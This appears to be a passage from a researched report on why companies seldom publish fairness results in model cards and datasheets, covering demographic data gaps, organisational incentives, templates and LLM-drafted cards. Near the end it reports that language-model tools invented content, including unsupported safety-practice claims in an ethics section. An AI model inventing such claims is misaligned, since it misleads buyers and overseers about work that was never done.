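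In *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2020) asked 38 practitioners at 26 organisations why firms lack demographic data. Nearly all saw the lack as a significant barrier. Companies that gathered their own data almost always had gender and age, but few had race. At one social media company, people who saw the results of a fairness assessment would ask, "Where's race?" Which data practitioners could use depended heavily on their industry.

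| Setting | What the company usually has | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring in the US | Gender and race, from government forms | Standard categories do not fit many people |
| US mortgages | Demographic data that the law requires lenders to collect | Engineers who build the models do not see the data |
| Other US consumer credit | Estimates of race, since the law nearly bars lenders from collecting it | The same, and estimates can be wrong |
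| Health care | Demographic data that clinicians need for treatment | Collecting data takes effort, and some groups are very small |
| Social media, advertising and similar services | Gender, age and region | Privacy rules, fear of lawsuits, users' distrust |
| Suppliers and consultants | Very little | Clients often do not share personal data |

Privacy law explains part of the pattern. The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, sets stricter rules for "special category" data. This category includes race and health data, which cover most records of disability, but not gender or age. The law does not necessarily forbid companies to collect such data to test for bias, and Britain's privacy regulator has published guidance on how to do it, but many companies, including American ones, would rather avoid the risk. Estimating people's race instead raises another legal question, because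 users who request a copy of their data might be entitled to see the estimate.

Lawyers also worry about what a test might reveal. If a company finds a disparity and does nothing about it, its own figures could become evidence against it. Not collecting the data avoids creating that evidence. A manager in finance said that regulators did not enforce the ban on lending discrimination based on sexual orientation because they understood how hard the data were to get.

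Users are also wary of sharing demographic information. When one social media team asked people whether they would share more of it to get more varied search results, the consensus was no. They wanted to know what the company would then stop showing them. Another company dropped the idea of asking about race because the public already distrusted its handling of data. Voluntary surveys in American finance get very low response rates.

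In finance, the way a company protects sensitive data can keep fairness results out of the model card. A compliance team with special access tests the finished model and sends it back if it discriminates. The engineers never see anyone's race, whether recorded or estimated, and may learn little about how their model affects different groups. If the engineers write the model card, they can report that the compliance team tested the model, but perhaps not the results.

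Teams therefore test what they can. One product manager said their company prioritized gender "because we can do something about that". The sample card for the smile detector likewise reported only gender and age. A table of results by gender may reflect what data a company stores more than where its model is likely to fail.

More categories would not automatically help. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) treats the design of such tests as a set of choices and trade-offs. One choice is when to stop adding categories. As Andrus and colleagues point out, five characteristics with four options each produce 1,024 combinations, and few practitioners feel entitled to decide which of these matter. When some practitioners picked groups that their company had no policy on, the policy team asked why they were testing for them. A substantial minority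 of the interviewees had shelved work for reasons like this.

Andrus and colleagues do not recommend simply collecting more sensitive data, because people can have good reasons to refuse and a company may gather it without any plan for acting on what it finds. Their best example of a use for such data comes from a hospital, where a model predicted worse outcomes from sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, for people who spoke English as a second language. Staff traced part of the problem to a lack of Spanish-language information about the infection. If they had removed the language field to make the model fairer, they would not have seen the difference.

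### Estimating what people have not said

Some companies fill the gap with statistics. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn measures fairness by race in the United States. About 6 percent of its American members have stated their race or ethnicity in a voluntary survey. They may differ from the other 94 percent, so a result for them may not hold for the rest. LinkedIn tried to correct for this and got the direction of the bias right, but its estimates of the size were not reliable.

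It now relies mainly on Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, a method that lenders also use. From a person's surname and location, and from census tables, the method calculates a probability for each of six racial or ethnic categories. LinkedIn does not assign anyone to a single category. Each member counts partly towards every group:

error rate for a group = sum of (probability of belonging to the group × error) / sum of the probabilities

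where "error" is 1 if the system failed that member and 0 if it did not.

Imperfect probabilities of race can make a gap in error rates look smaller than it is. Suppose a system fails 14 percent of 1,000 Black members and 4 percent of 9,000 others, and that errors do not otherwise depend on surname or location. The method gives the Black members an average probability of 0.55 of being Black, and gives the others 0.05. These probabilities add up to the correct total of 1,000, but 450 of that comes from people who are not Black. The estimated error rate for Black members is then (550 × 14% + 450 × 4%) / 1,000, or 9.5 percent, and the estimate for everyone else is 4.5 percent. The estimated gap is 5 percentage points, while the real one is 10. If errors are concentrated in mostly Black neighbourhoods, the method may overstate the gap instead. A team that uses this method in a model card should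 note these possible errors next to the figures.

LinkedIn takes elaborate privacy precautions. One team holds the demographic estimates and another holds the model's results. They exchange only encrypted data, and nobody decrypts anything except the totals. The company deletes the individual estimates afterwards. It has measured two of its ranking systems this way, so the approach can work on a large scale, but a five-person team filling in a card could not build anything similar. Some practitioners also reject guessing people's demographics on principle. One who worked in hiring told Andrus and colleagues that they would be "deeply opposed" to it there.

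Using only the people whose group is known has its own risks. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) compared tests on data with complete race and sex labels to tests on the same kind of data with some labels missing. The pattern of missing labels affected both the disparities the tests found and the remedy they pointed to. Readers of a model card would therefore need to know what share of people had a recorded group, and preferably why the others did not. None of the nine sections in Mitchell and colleagues' template is specifically for this information.

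### Building on someone else's model

Writing about possible uses is much harder when a model has no particular use. IBM's developers already had this problem in 2019 with models for shared catalogues, because they could not foresee how others would use them. A general-purpose language model may summarise medical notes for one customer and sort job applications for another. The groups at risk and what an error means differ between these uses.

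The knowledge is also split between companies. The developer of a language model knows something about its training data but little about the final users. A company that builds a product on the model may know its users well but usually cannot inspect the training data. It can copy the developer's warnings into its own card, as many people on Hugging Face do, but those warnings were not about its product. If the developer replaces the model with a new version, the company's test results may no longer hold.

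Researchers do not seem to have followed a team through documenting such a product, at least in work from 2025 and 2026. The nearest account is *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane, 2026), a company's report on testing its own software, which helps American health insurers decide in advance whether to pay for a treatment. The software combines language models with more structured programming. It reads a patient's records and the insurer's guidelines, then recommends either approval or review by a human, never refusal.

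The narrow task made a fairness test possible. Approval rates can differ between men and women for sound medical reasons, so the researchers compared error rates across 7,166 cases under 27 guidelines, counting an error whenever the software disagreed with an experienced nurse. They decided beforehand that a difference of less than 5 percentage points would not matter in practice, and accepted two groups as equivalent only if the whole 95 percent confidence interval lay within that margin. Most comparisons, which covered sex, age and a rough measure of income based on insurance type, met this standard.

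The researchers reported the comparison by race as inconclusive. They included only patients whose medical records stated their race, and the groups of white and non-white patients were too small for a firm answer. Reporting the result this way is more useful to an insurer than leaving a blank or claiming to have found no significant difference.

The results for the other groups should also be read with caution. All three researchers work for Anterior, and their test treats the nurse's decision as correct. If nurses sent one group's requests for further review too readily and the software did the same, the test would record no errors. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025), from a team led by Google researchers, argues more generally that equal performance across groups is not a reliable sign of fairness when the data accurately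 reflect an unequal world. It recommends that testers state their assumptions about what causes the differences between groups, which would add another hard question to the form.

The makers of the underlying language models could not have put Anterior's figures in their cards, because the errors depend on the insurers' guidelines, the patients' records and the rest of the software. A company like Anterior has to run its own tests and report the results by group. The supplier's card can still help with questions the company cannot investigate itself, such as what went into the training data, if the supplier has answered them.

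## What in an organisation decides whether documentation gets done?

At most of the companies researchers have studied, the people responsible for documentation also have product work to do, and they usually put the product work first. Documentation gets done more often where managers have made it part of somebody's job, although staff who see no point in it can still fill in a template without thinking about fairness.

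The broadest evidence comes from Deng and colleagues' review of 161 studies. They started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until they found nothing new. More than 120 of the studies mention that companies give responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. This complaint appears from the earliest studies, published in 2019, through those of 2025.

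That is about three-quarters of the studies, not three-quarters of companies. The interview studies had 27 participants on average, mostly in Western countries. Deng and colleagues give the share of studies with American participants as about 80 percent in one place and 38 percent in another, but they state clearly that only nine studies included anyone from Asia. The review therefore can't explain why Alibaba's model cards contain fewer risk-related words than Google's. It also covers little research on generative AI, and Deng and colleagues call for studies inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

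People who volunteer for these interviews may care more about the subject than their colleagues do, which would affect the obstacles they mention. An engineer who wants to test for bias will complain about deadlines and managers, while one who thinks the subject is irrelevant has no reason to complain about a lack of time for it.

### From volunteers to assigned work

In studies from 2018 to 2022, documentation connected with responsible AI was often missing. Where it existed, someone had usually written it informally and on their own initiative. The review by Deng and colleagues cites six studies for the missing documentation, but four of them are the studies by Heger, Holstein, Andrus, and Chang and Custis, so it does not independently confirm what those researchers found.

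Relying on individual initiative had weaknesses. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) drew on interviews with 26 practitioners, 11 of whom did their responsible AI work outside their official jobs. When nobody was sure whose role the work was, it didn't get done. A few interviewees described stress connected with the work. If a model card depends on a volunteer, it may go out of date once that person changes jobs.

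Later studies more often describe documentation as a routine task for particular people. Practitioners record the results of tests on a model's output, and some keep internal databases of failures that users have reported. Deng and colleagues also report that documenting ongoing tests now counts towards some practitioners' performance targets.

There is little evidence for those targets. Deng and colleagues write that "several" studies found them but cite only two, one about involving domain experts in producing training data and the other about how people learn responsible AI at work. Neither appears to be mainly about documentation, and the review doesn't estimate how many companies have such targets.

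The general trend is easier to believe, although the earlier and later studies mostly involved different people at different companies. One exception is a study by Emmanuelle Vaast, who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as an important issue, but that could happen without anyone writing more model cards. The review's definition of documentation is also broad enough to include a database of user complaints, so a company could contribute to the trend without ever reporting results by group.

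### Who gets the credit?

Documentation takes its authors time and mostly benefits other people. Suppose an engineer at the speech-recognition company has a week left before a release. She could compare the error rates for native and second-language speakers, or she could fix a fault that a large customer has complained about. Fixing the fault would please the customer, and her manager would know she did it. The comparison would mainly benefit people phoning a housing office, who will never hear of her, and it may reveal a problem that delays the release.

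Deng and colleagues found that leaders tend to resist responsible AI work when it would cost money or delay a launch, and that they prefer to hire for product and model development. Some practitioners had colleagues who avoided responsible AI because other work came with more resources. A participant in Heger and colleagues' study complained that nobody rewards paperwork.

A performance target could change what the engineer does, but a lot depends on what it counts. If her manager counts finished model cards, she can meet the target with cards that leave the results by group blank. A target for cards with error rates for each group would be harder to meet without running the test. Even then, she could choose groups that the company already has data on, or groups where she expects good results.

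### "We have people that do that"

Deng and colleagues list unclear ownership of documentation as a remaining problem. They cite *Power and Play* (Widder, Dabbish and colleagues, 2024), which is indirect evidence because it studies how teams discuss ethics. The researchers had teams play a game about AI ethics, then asked the players how such conversations usually went at work.

One participant said these issues were not his job, because a specialist committee and a member of his team dealt with them: "we have people that do that". Others worried about this division of labour, and one called it "a huge problem".

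A specialist committee cannot write a model card alone because it needs facts from the people who built the model. If the engineers think fairness is the committee's responsibility, and the committee is waiting for the engineers to send results, both can leave the fairness section blank in good faith.

Deng and colleagues recommend that companies name someone responsible and give that person staff, the authority to make decisions and a way to raise concerns with senior people. Without that authority, the owner of the speech recogniser's card could report the 14 percent error rate for second-language speakers but could not require anyone to reduce it before launch.

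Even people who feel responsible may keep quiet. One woman in the study by Widder and colleagues had heard that she was "too negative at work" and was saving her disagreements for the subjects she felt most strongly about. Another enjoyed dystopian science fiction and wanted to draw on it when discussing AI ethics at work, but said she probably would not mention it in a formal ethical impact review. A third said engineers sometimes dismissed a concern as "an edge case, that's never going to happen". Problems serious enough to threaten the product got attention, but by then people saw them as product questions.

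Small groups can easily look like edge cases. In the example of 10,000 test calls, each of the 24 subgroups of second-language speakers had about 42 callers, or 0.4 percent of the total. A product manager who thinks in percentages of customers will find it hard to see any of them as a priority.

The forms can also narrow the discussion. One participant described internal tools whose guided questions, such as whether a system used protected demographic information, left less room to discuss the system's wider effects on society. An engineer could truthfully answer "no" to that question and never find out how well the system worked for each group.

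Participants spoke more freely when their managers were absent. One said that what she discussed in the game was "not going to impact my paycheck next month". But subordinates in a team that played with its manager present said they did not feel censored, so a good manager may be able to reduce the problem.

### Deadlines and new versions

Responsible AI staff often work to timetables and budgets that product teams set. In some of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners said this left them time only for superficial bias tests, although they knew how to do deeper ones.

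If labelling each call by the caller's language background takes a minute, labelling 10,000 calls for the speech company's test would take one person 167 hours, or about four weeks. Someone who learns of the release two weeks beforehand could label only about half of them.

But a sample of roughly 480 second-language callers instead of 1,000 would still be useful. The 95 percent interval around their 14 percent error rate would run from about 11 to 17 percent, still far above the 4 percent for native speakers. A short deadline is therefore a reasonable excuse for omitting results on small combinations of groups, but a weaker one for omitting all results by group.

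Teams then have to update a finished card as the model changes. Practitioners told researchers that they struggled to maintain documentation when versions changed rapidly. At IBM, documenting one model took 33 hours even after the team had learned from its first attempt. A company that released a new version every month and wrote a new card from scratch each time would need about a fifth of one person's working hours for each model. Updating an existing card should take much less time, but someone still has to rerun the tests and check whether the old warnings apply.

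If nobody updates the card when the model changes, it can mislead people even if everything in it was true when it was written. A buyer may read that the recogniser gets 14 percent of second-language speakers' calls wrong when the current version gets 8 or 20 percent wrong. Mitchell and colleagues' template includes the model's date and version, so a careful reader can at least notice that the card describes an older version.

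### Too few people

Deng and colleagues found that responsible AI teams were repeatedly described as severely understaffed. The teams particularly lacked designers, policy specialists and people who work with users. Engineers with the skills to test for fairness were often busy developing the main product. The remaining staff took on work outside their roles, which many studies link to burnout.

A team of three that supports fifty products can send a template to every product team, but it can't help many of them find test data or interpret an odd result. It may only be able to check whether each form was returned. Some practitioners feared that their own processes were becoming this kind of box-ticking because they lacked resources.

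Start-ups have even less to spare. In one of the studies in the review, people at small businesses recognised the value of testing for bias, but the pressure to survive left little room for it. The 39 hours that IBM's staff spent on their first model would be almost a fifth of a five-person company's combined working week. One advantage of a small firm is that the people who know the answers probably sit in the same room. But if one of them leaves, the others may not know why the team built the dataset as it did.

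Strong commitment does not make up for missing time or authority. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, interviewed 14 people involved with AI systems used against human trafficking, a field in which most people share a moral purpose. Whether they could act on an ethical concern still depended partly on time, resources and a mandate. One researcher credited the team's fieldwork to the "luxury of time" at a research institute. Another decided that a tool to detect forced labour needed long contact with its future users, but had no way to arrange it and lost motivation.

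The study has no findings on datasheets or model cards, but it recommends recording the reasons for design decisions, including the alternatives a team rejected. One team decided not to collect photographs of workers because they might put the workers at risk. A datasheet that only described the finished dataset would not record that decision, so the next team might add photographs without knowing why they had been left out.

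### Staff who think it does not apply to them

Time, staff and a clear owner help most when somebody wants to do the work. In *I Don't Think RAI [responsible AI] Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied people who did not want to do it. In 2023 the researchers spent about 22 hours at a technology organisation, mostly watching meetings and working sessions, and interviewed some of the staff. The organisation had much of what reviewers recommend, including a governance team, templates, training and individual coaching.

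The data scientists mostly ignored it. One of them, filling in a template for a system's design, completed only the section on data sources, which helped with her current task, and skipped those on fairness and validation. A developer said she would use the assessment templates only if she had to. Another team filled in its templates afterwards, only to show clients that it had complied. At project meetings that the governance team attended, responsible AI came up only once, in passing. When the researchers asked a data scientist about possible concerns with a project, the data scientist immediately said there were none.

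Nahar and colleagues suspect that news coverage had led staff to associate unfairness with race and gender, so they saw no problem in projects that did not obviously involve either. A simpler explanation may be that missing a client deadline had consequences and skipping a section on fairness apparently did not, so busy staff sensibly ignored it. The study covers one organisation, and the researchers worked from notes because they were not allowed to record, so its evidence is too limited to show which explanation matters more. Still, it suggests that hiring a governance team is not enough if the people who hold the facts see no reason to cooperate.

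The researchers then tried to make the risks seem real. They built a program that used a language model to turn a project description into short stories about severe and unexpected harm the project might cause. In their example, software that schedules lift repairs learns that hardly anyone uses the accessible lift and keeps putting off its maintenance. The lift then breaks down, trapping the one employee who depends on it.

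To test the stories, Nahar and colleagues advertised a study of machine-learning evaluation, without emphasising responsible AI, and analysed results from 29 practitioners. Each looked for possible harms from their own project in two rounds, using fairness goals from Microsoft's impact assessment guide. They worked without stories in the first round, and in the second the researchers randomly gave some the surprising stories and others more ordinary ones, which a language model had written from a single instruction.

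| Average per person | Ordinary stories | Surprising stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes in first round, without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes in second round | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed in first round | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Harms listed in second round | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| New categories of harm in second round | 0.3 | 1.4 |

People who read the surprising stories spent twice as long on the second round as those who read ordinary ones, and each found about one more new category of harm. One participant, whose project involved generating computer code, said of responsible AI, "I don't really believe in it, to be honest," and listed no harms in the first round. After reading the stories, the participant still found one of them implausible but accepted that the system could be biased where code was not in English.

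The difference between the groups is large for such a small study, and it remained after the researchers allowed for people's experience and earlier interest in the subject. But extra minutes can be a sign of confusion as well as thought. People were also thinking aloud with a researcher present, which tends to make people more thorough. The comparison between rounds is weaker than the comparison between groups because everyone had already practised by the time they saw a story.

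The stories may also have a drawback. The researchers designed them to be severe, and found that some were so dramatic they were hard to relate to. A team that has just read about a trapped employee may look for similar disasters and pay less attention to a dull, common fault, such as a higher error rate for some callers.

Two months later, Nahar and colleagues wrote to 25 of the participants, and nine replied. The six who had read the surprising stories described changes such as recruiting more diverse people for data collection. The three from the other group gave vaguer answers. The replies were all self-reported and too few to show whether the effect lasted.

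Even researchers who were looking for people unconvinced by responsible AI had trouble finding them. Only two of the 29 participants openly dismissed it. Five were already enthusiasts, and the kind of story made little difference to what those five found. Other studies of practitioners usually mention ethics or fairness when recruiting, so they have probably missed many more of the unconvinced.

### Why makers keep bad results to themselves

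A team can measure its results by group and still decide not to publish them. The makers of software that detects images of child sexual abuse had been especially secretive. Platforms use this software to find images that nobody has previously identified, and investigators use it to decide which cases to examine first. If it works badly for some children, images of their abuse are less likely to be found.

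François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, attribute companies' failure to publish results partly to a "tragedy of first movers", in which no company wants to be the first to publish imperfect results without competitors' figures for comparison.

Whether publishing an error rate hurts sales depends on how buyers treat products without one. Suppose a housing office is choosing between two speech recognisers, one with a published error rate of 14 percent for second-language speakers and one with no published rate. A careful buyer would ask the second company for its rate or assume it is no better, but a hurried buyer may prefer the product without a known fault. If enough buyers are hurried, the company that published its rate loses sales.

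François and colleagues also point to the lack of competition. Fewer than five companies sell classifiers for previously unidentified abuse images, customers are few, and changing supplier is expensive. They argue that in the rest of AI, hundreds of models compete for developers, so makers gained trust by documenting their models. Competition may help explain why nearly every popular model on Hugging Face has a card. It does not explain what the cards contain very well, because Chae and colleagues found that, among popular models, downloads barely predicted how much information about risk a card contained.

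Child-safety companies also have reasons specific to their work. In most countries, possessing the images needed for testing is illegal, and offenders might use a list of weaknesses to avoid detection. François and colleagues reply that offenders find weaknesses anyway, so secrecy is poor protection on its own. They suggest that a trusted organisation securely store test images, run each company's classifier on them, and return results by group in a standard format. This would give companies comparable figures, though each would still have to agree to publish its own.

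In November 2026, OpenAI published a model card for its new classifier without waiting for its competitors. The card reports results by estimated age, race and sex. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the main detection signal flagged about 61 percent of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 85 to 90 percent for the other racial groups.

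Mitchell, the lead author of the original model cards paper, co-wrote both articles. This is close to the use intended in that paper: a company tests its model on separate groups, finds a serious disparity and tells people who can act on it. A platform that uses the classifier could lower the score at which it flags an image, or send more images to human reviewers. But if the test images are typical of real cases, abuse of Black children will more often go undetected until someone makes such a change.

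Rodriguez and colleagues say that fear of criticism, and even of liability, is a major obstacle to this sort of openness. They credit OpenAI with revealing the disparity and want it to investigate the causes and show improvement. They also point out that nobody can tell whether competing classifiers are better, because their makers do not publish model cards.

One friendly reception doesn't show that the fear is groundless. Transparency campaigners have good reason to praise a company that tries it, but a lawyer suing the company would search the same figures for evidence against it. OpenAI also has many other products, so a bad result for one classifier may hurt it less than it would hurt a firm that sells little else.

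### Does the business case help?

Practitioners often try to win leaders' support for responsible AI by arguing that it keeps customers' trust, protects the company's reputation and reduces later legal costs. Some business scholars in the review by Deng and colleagues go further and want its financial value to be central to company strategy. Customer interest seems to help too. In two studies, work on explaining AI decisions gained support once people inside the company saw that customers wanted it. Regulation is another argument that leaders find hard to ignore.

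Critics reply that a company persuaded by profit will do only what is profitable. Some studies describe companies that used fairness tools mainly for public relations, or adopted ethical practices only where these suited the business. Practitioners in many of the studies thought appeals to profit were more likely to produce superficial compliance than real change. Nahar and colleagues quote a participant in earlier research who said, "Fairness for many companies is just a small checkbox."

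An appeal to profit can secure funding for staff and labelled test data, and a team with neither will find it hard to measure anything. The appeal becomes less useful once the results are in. If a speech recogniser has error rates of 4 percent for native speakers and 4.2 percent for everyone else, publishing them is good advertising. If the second figure is 14 percent, a company that documents its products for the sake of its reputation has a reason to leave it out.

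A specific request from a customer changes that calculation. If the housing office won't buy a recogniser without seeing error rates for both groups, the company can no longer protect the sale by leaving out the 14 percent figure.

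## Can better templates, tools or automatic drafting solve the problem?

Better templates and software make model cards easier to write, so a team might write one even when it has little reason to, for example because no customer insists on seeing error rates. So far these tools have helped most with technical details, which teams were already more likely to fill in. They have helped less with fairness, and language models used to write the cards have sometimes invented ethical content.

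### A reminder beside the code

Data scientists do much of their work in notebooks, which are files that mix code, its results and written notes. After their audit found few model cards that discussed ethics, Bhat and colleagues built DocML, an extension for the notebook program JupyterLab. It keeps an outline of the model card open next to the code. Pointing at a heading shows a short explanation of what belongs there, and links lead to good examples from other models. When the writer exports the card, DocML lists any sections still empty.

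DocML also links sections of the card to the code they describe, so a reviewer can jump from the paragraph on data cleaning to the lines that do the cleaning. This should make it easier to notice when someone has changed the code but not the card.

The researchers tested DocML in a study of 16 people with notebook experience and randomly chose eight to use it. They gave everyone a notebook with a short, poor model card that contradicted the notebook in three places, and didn't mention the contradictions. Participants had about 20 minutes to choose between two models and improve the card, and another 20 to build a new model and update the card to match.

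Three of the eight people with DocML wrote about ethics, and none of the eight without it did. One described the sensitive information the model used and how the model might affect two particular groups. The other two noted that the model used race and ethnicity. The paper does not report that any of the three added error rates by group. If DocML had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in five.

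One of the three had watched a tutorial about DocML, but a technical fault kept the tool from working for them until the end of the second task. If that person is counted as not having DocML, the result is two of seven with the tool against one of nine without it, which is hardly evidence of an effect.

DocML did not help people find the contradictions either. Each group had eight people and each card had three contradictions, so each group could fix up to 24. The DocML users fixed 9 and the others fixed 10. Only one person in the DocML group fixed more than one, and that person's copy of DocML had not worked. Most of the other DocML users did use the links to navigate the code, while people without the links spent a lot of effort searching for the right lines.

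Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their laboratory study was a poor test of DocML as a reminder, because they had just told both groups about model cards. In ordinary work, where nobody has mentioned model cards for months, DocML might make more difference, or it might become another panel that people learn to ignore.

An earlier tool, Google's Model Card Toolkit, released in 2020, copies statistics and test results from a developer's code into a card. Bhat and colleagues searched GitHub for projects using it and ended up with one usable card. They suspect that the toolkit was not widely adopted because it offers little help with the sections people have to write themselves, such as intended use and ethics.

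### Templates that teams helped to design

Google's data cards came out of two years of work with product and research teams, which produced 22 finished cards. Pushkarna and colleagues found that it helped to ask about each subject at three levels of detail, which they call telescopes, periscopes and microscopes. On sensitive personal attributes, for example:

- The telescope asks whether the dataset contains any, and offers a list to tick.
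- The periscope asks whether the creators collected each one on purpose, or whether someone could infer it from the rest of the data.
- The microscope asks why the dataset includes them and how this might affect its use.

A buyer would learn very little from a ticked box marked "language" for the speech recogniser's training calls. The share of second-language speakers would be more useful, and an explanation of why there were so few would be more useful still. Teams found the microscope questions hardest because they had to explain things they knew but had never written down. But these were also the answers that helped people judge risks and plan what to do about them.

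Teams also need a way to decide which questions to add for an unusual dataset. Google's method, OFTEn, is named after five headings: origins, factuals, transformations, experience, and n=1, meaning a single example. A team lists these down the side of a grid, writes who, what, when, where, why and how across the top, and uses the grid to come up with questions about one subject. If the subject is consent, the questions under origins include who set the terms and when they expire. Under transformations, the team might ask whether anyone removed the records of people who had withdrawn consent. A team using a template that mentions consent only under data collection could easily miss that question.

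Google has published its workshop exercises as the Data Cards Playbook. Teams in the workshops had to agree on who would read their card and what those readers needed. This should help with the common problem of writing only for oneself, but it adds meetings to a job that teams already find too long.

Writing a card did change one of the datasets. A team had noticed that some models were using people's names to guess their gender, and that earlier training data had too few names that were non-American or uncommon in English. It built a more geographically varied collection of biographies from Wikipedia. Writing the card took about 20 hours and led the team to rethink how it had selected the data, which delayed the project. Experts who discussed the card with the team pointed out that the data made it hard to establish a person's gender. The team settled on a definition based on gendered words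 in the text, and the card explains why the dataset leaves out non-binary people.

This is a good example of an author learning by writing, but the team had set out to fix a bias and was probably more willing than most to reconsider. The account comes from the people who designed the template and helped write the card, and they describe their evidence as qualitative and anecdotal.

In another case, a team labelled people in photographs by perceived age and gender for research on fairness in computer vision. It disclosed in its card that nearly 40 percent of the age labels were "unknown", which prompted internal reviewers to ask whether that was acceptable. The team traced the problem to the many people who took up less than 1 percent of a picture, and added a section about it.

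The template worked less well when teams took shortcuts. They often copied a finished card for a similar dataset instead of starting from the blank version. This saved time, but it also carried over answers that were wrong for the new dataset and left out any questions the previous team had deleted. People also wrote "N/A" when they were unsure of an answer. Google responded by having reviewers rate finished cards on five qualities, including accountability and risk, and give evidence and a suggested improvement for each rating. The reviewers' earlier comments had often been too vague for teams to act on.

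Microsoft (2022) edited the original datasheet questions for industry after several years of research and pilot studies. In its template, Microsoft warns that often no single person knows all the answers, and tells teams to decide who will answer each question. Someone who does not know an answer should find a colleague who does. The people Heger and colleagues interviewed had mostly left blank the questions they couldn't answer.

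Heger and colleagues also suggested adapting the form to people's answers. If a creator answers that a dataset identifies people by age or gender, the form could show a follow-up question about whether the mix of groups is likely to cause differences in performance, then link to instructions for testing this. This would be a real improvement on a general question about unfair treatment, which several participants could not see how to answer. There seems to be no published comparison of Microsoft's template with the original, so it is unclear whether teams write more about fairness when they use Microsoft's version.

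### Records that software can read

Most datasheets are ordinary text, which makes them hard to search or compare in large numbers. *Open Datasheets* (Cintron Roman, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2023) proposed a format for public datasets that both people and software can read. Creators can fill it in without writing code and save the result directly to GitHub. According to Microsoft, the format builds on Data Package, an existing standard for describing data files, and adds responsible-AI questions from the company's own template. Croissant, a format released in 2024 by the consortium MLCommons, does a similar job for machine-learning datasets and has optional fields for biases, limitations and sensitive information.

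With a record like this, a program can check that the licence is on a recognised list, that the files are at their listed locations, and that the number of rows is right. For a free-text field on bias, it can easily check only that the field isn't empty, so "This dataset may contain biases" would pass. DocML's warning about empty sections has the same weakness.

Machine-readable records could do more for fairness if they stored test results as numbers. Suppose the speech company's record gave the 4 and 14 percent error rates in separate fields, with the number of calls behind each. The housing office's software could combine these rates with its own mix of callers to calculate an expected error rate of 9 percent. It could also reject any product whose record lacked such figures. But people would first have to agree on the fields, and the groups that matter for a speech recogniser differ from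 those that matter for a model that reads X-rays.

### From repository to finished card

Language models can now write an entire card. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, describe a system called MCGenie, which works as follows:

1. It collects the files that developers published with a model, such as settings and code, along with any research paper. It leaves out the model's own numbers and shortens files that are too long.
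2. It gives these to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a template based on the one by Mitchell and colleagues.
3. The language model fills in every section. It must cite a file for each piece of information and write "Insufficient information" where the files do not contain an answer.

To test MCGenie, the researchers removed the existing cards from 48 of the most popular models on Hugging Face and had it write new ones. They then had language models compare each section with the files it cited. By this test, 26 of the 48 cards (54 percent) had no errors, and the rest had one to three faulty sections.

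About 60 percent of the errors were statements that did not match the source, such as a wrong dataset size. Another 23 percent were unsupported guesses, such as one card's claim that a model specialised in a particular language, apparently based on the model's name. Most of the rest were citations that the checkers could not verify, sometimes because the researchers had removed the file or because two sources disagreed.

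The figure of 54 percent is less certain than it looks. One of the two main checkers was Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same model that had written the cards, and the researchers did not confirm the reported errors by hand. A section that reads "Insufficient information" presumably counts as correct, so a card could pass with nothing in it about fairness. The number of blank sections is therefore more informative:

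| Section | Blank in human-written cards (of 48) | Blank in MCGenie's cards (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of model | 0 | 0 |
| Main intended uses | 0 | 0 |
| Uses out of scope | 19 | 16 |
| Training datasets | 3 | 17 |
| Results by single factor | 14 | 20 |
| Results by combination of factors | 44 | 41 |
| Ethical considerations | 13 | 15 |
| Caveats | 3 | 12 |
| Recommendations | 3 | 11 |

The researchers kept only human-written cards with at least 1,000 words, so these should have been among the best on the site. Even so, 44 of the 48 had no results for combinations of factors. MCGenie left this section blank slightly less often, so it may have recovered a few results that authors had reported only in a paper. These results may not be about groups of people, since a factor can also be a camera or a type of lighting.

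MCGenie depended heavily on the research papers. Twenty-six of the models had one. When the researchers withheld these papers, MCGenie found no results broken down by combination of factors for any of the 26 models, and nothing on ethics for 18. A student who uploads a model without a paper would probably get a card with similar gaps.

Toma and colleagues also report that MCGenie's cards were very similar in meaning to the human-written ones, with an average score of 0.9 out of 1. This score is misleading for fairness, because a section left blank in both cards counts as an almost perfect match. That is why the section on results by combination of factors was among the most similar, while the section on caveats and recommendations was among the least similar.

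### Invented ethics

The same researchers built a simpler tool, MCTidy, which only rearranges an existing card under standard headings. It kept most of the original information and rarely put anything in the wrong place. But it added or misread something in 10 percent of all sections and in 31 percent of those on ethical considerations. In ten cards, it filled the ethics section with the template's description of that section. In the card for a DeepSeek model, it added broad claims about safety practices that were not in the original.

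Toma and colleagues consider these additions vague, easy to correct and low-risk. That seems too generous, because a buyer who has only the new card cannot tell that the claim about safety practices came from the software. An invented safety practice also seems more serious than a wrong dataset size, because it suggests that somebody did work that may never have happened.

*MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found similar gaps in a larger test. The researchers gathered 2,541 models and datasets that each had a paper, a GitHub page and a Hugging Face page. To produce a reference card for each, one language model picked out relevant passages, three smaller ones wrote drafts, and an editor model checked the drafts against the sources and combined them. The researchers then had ten language models write the same cards from the paper alone and counted how many of the reference card's fields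 each model filled in.

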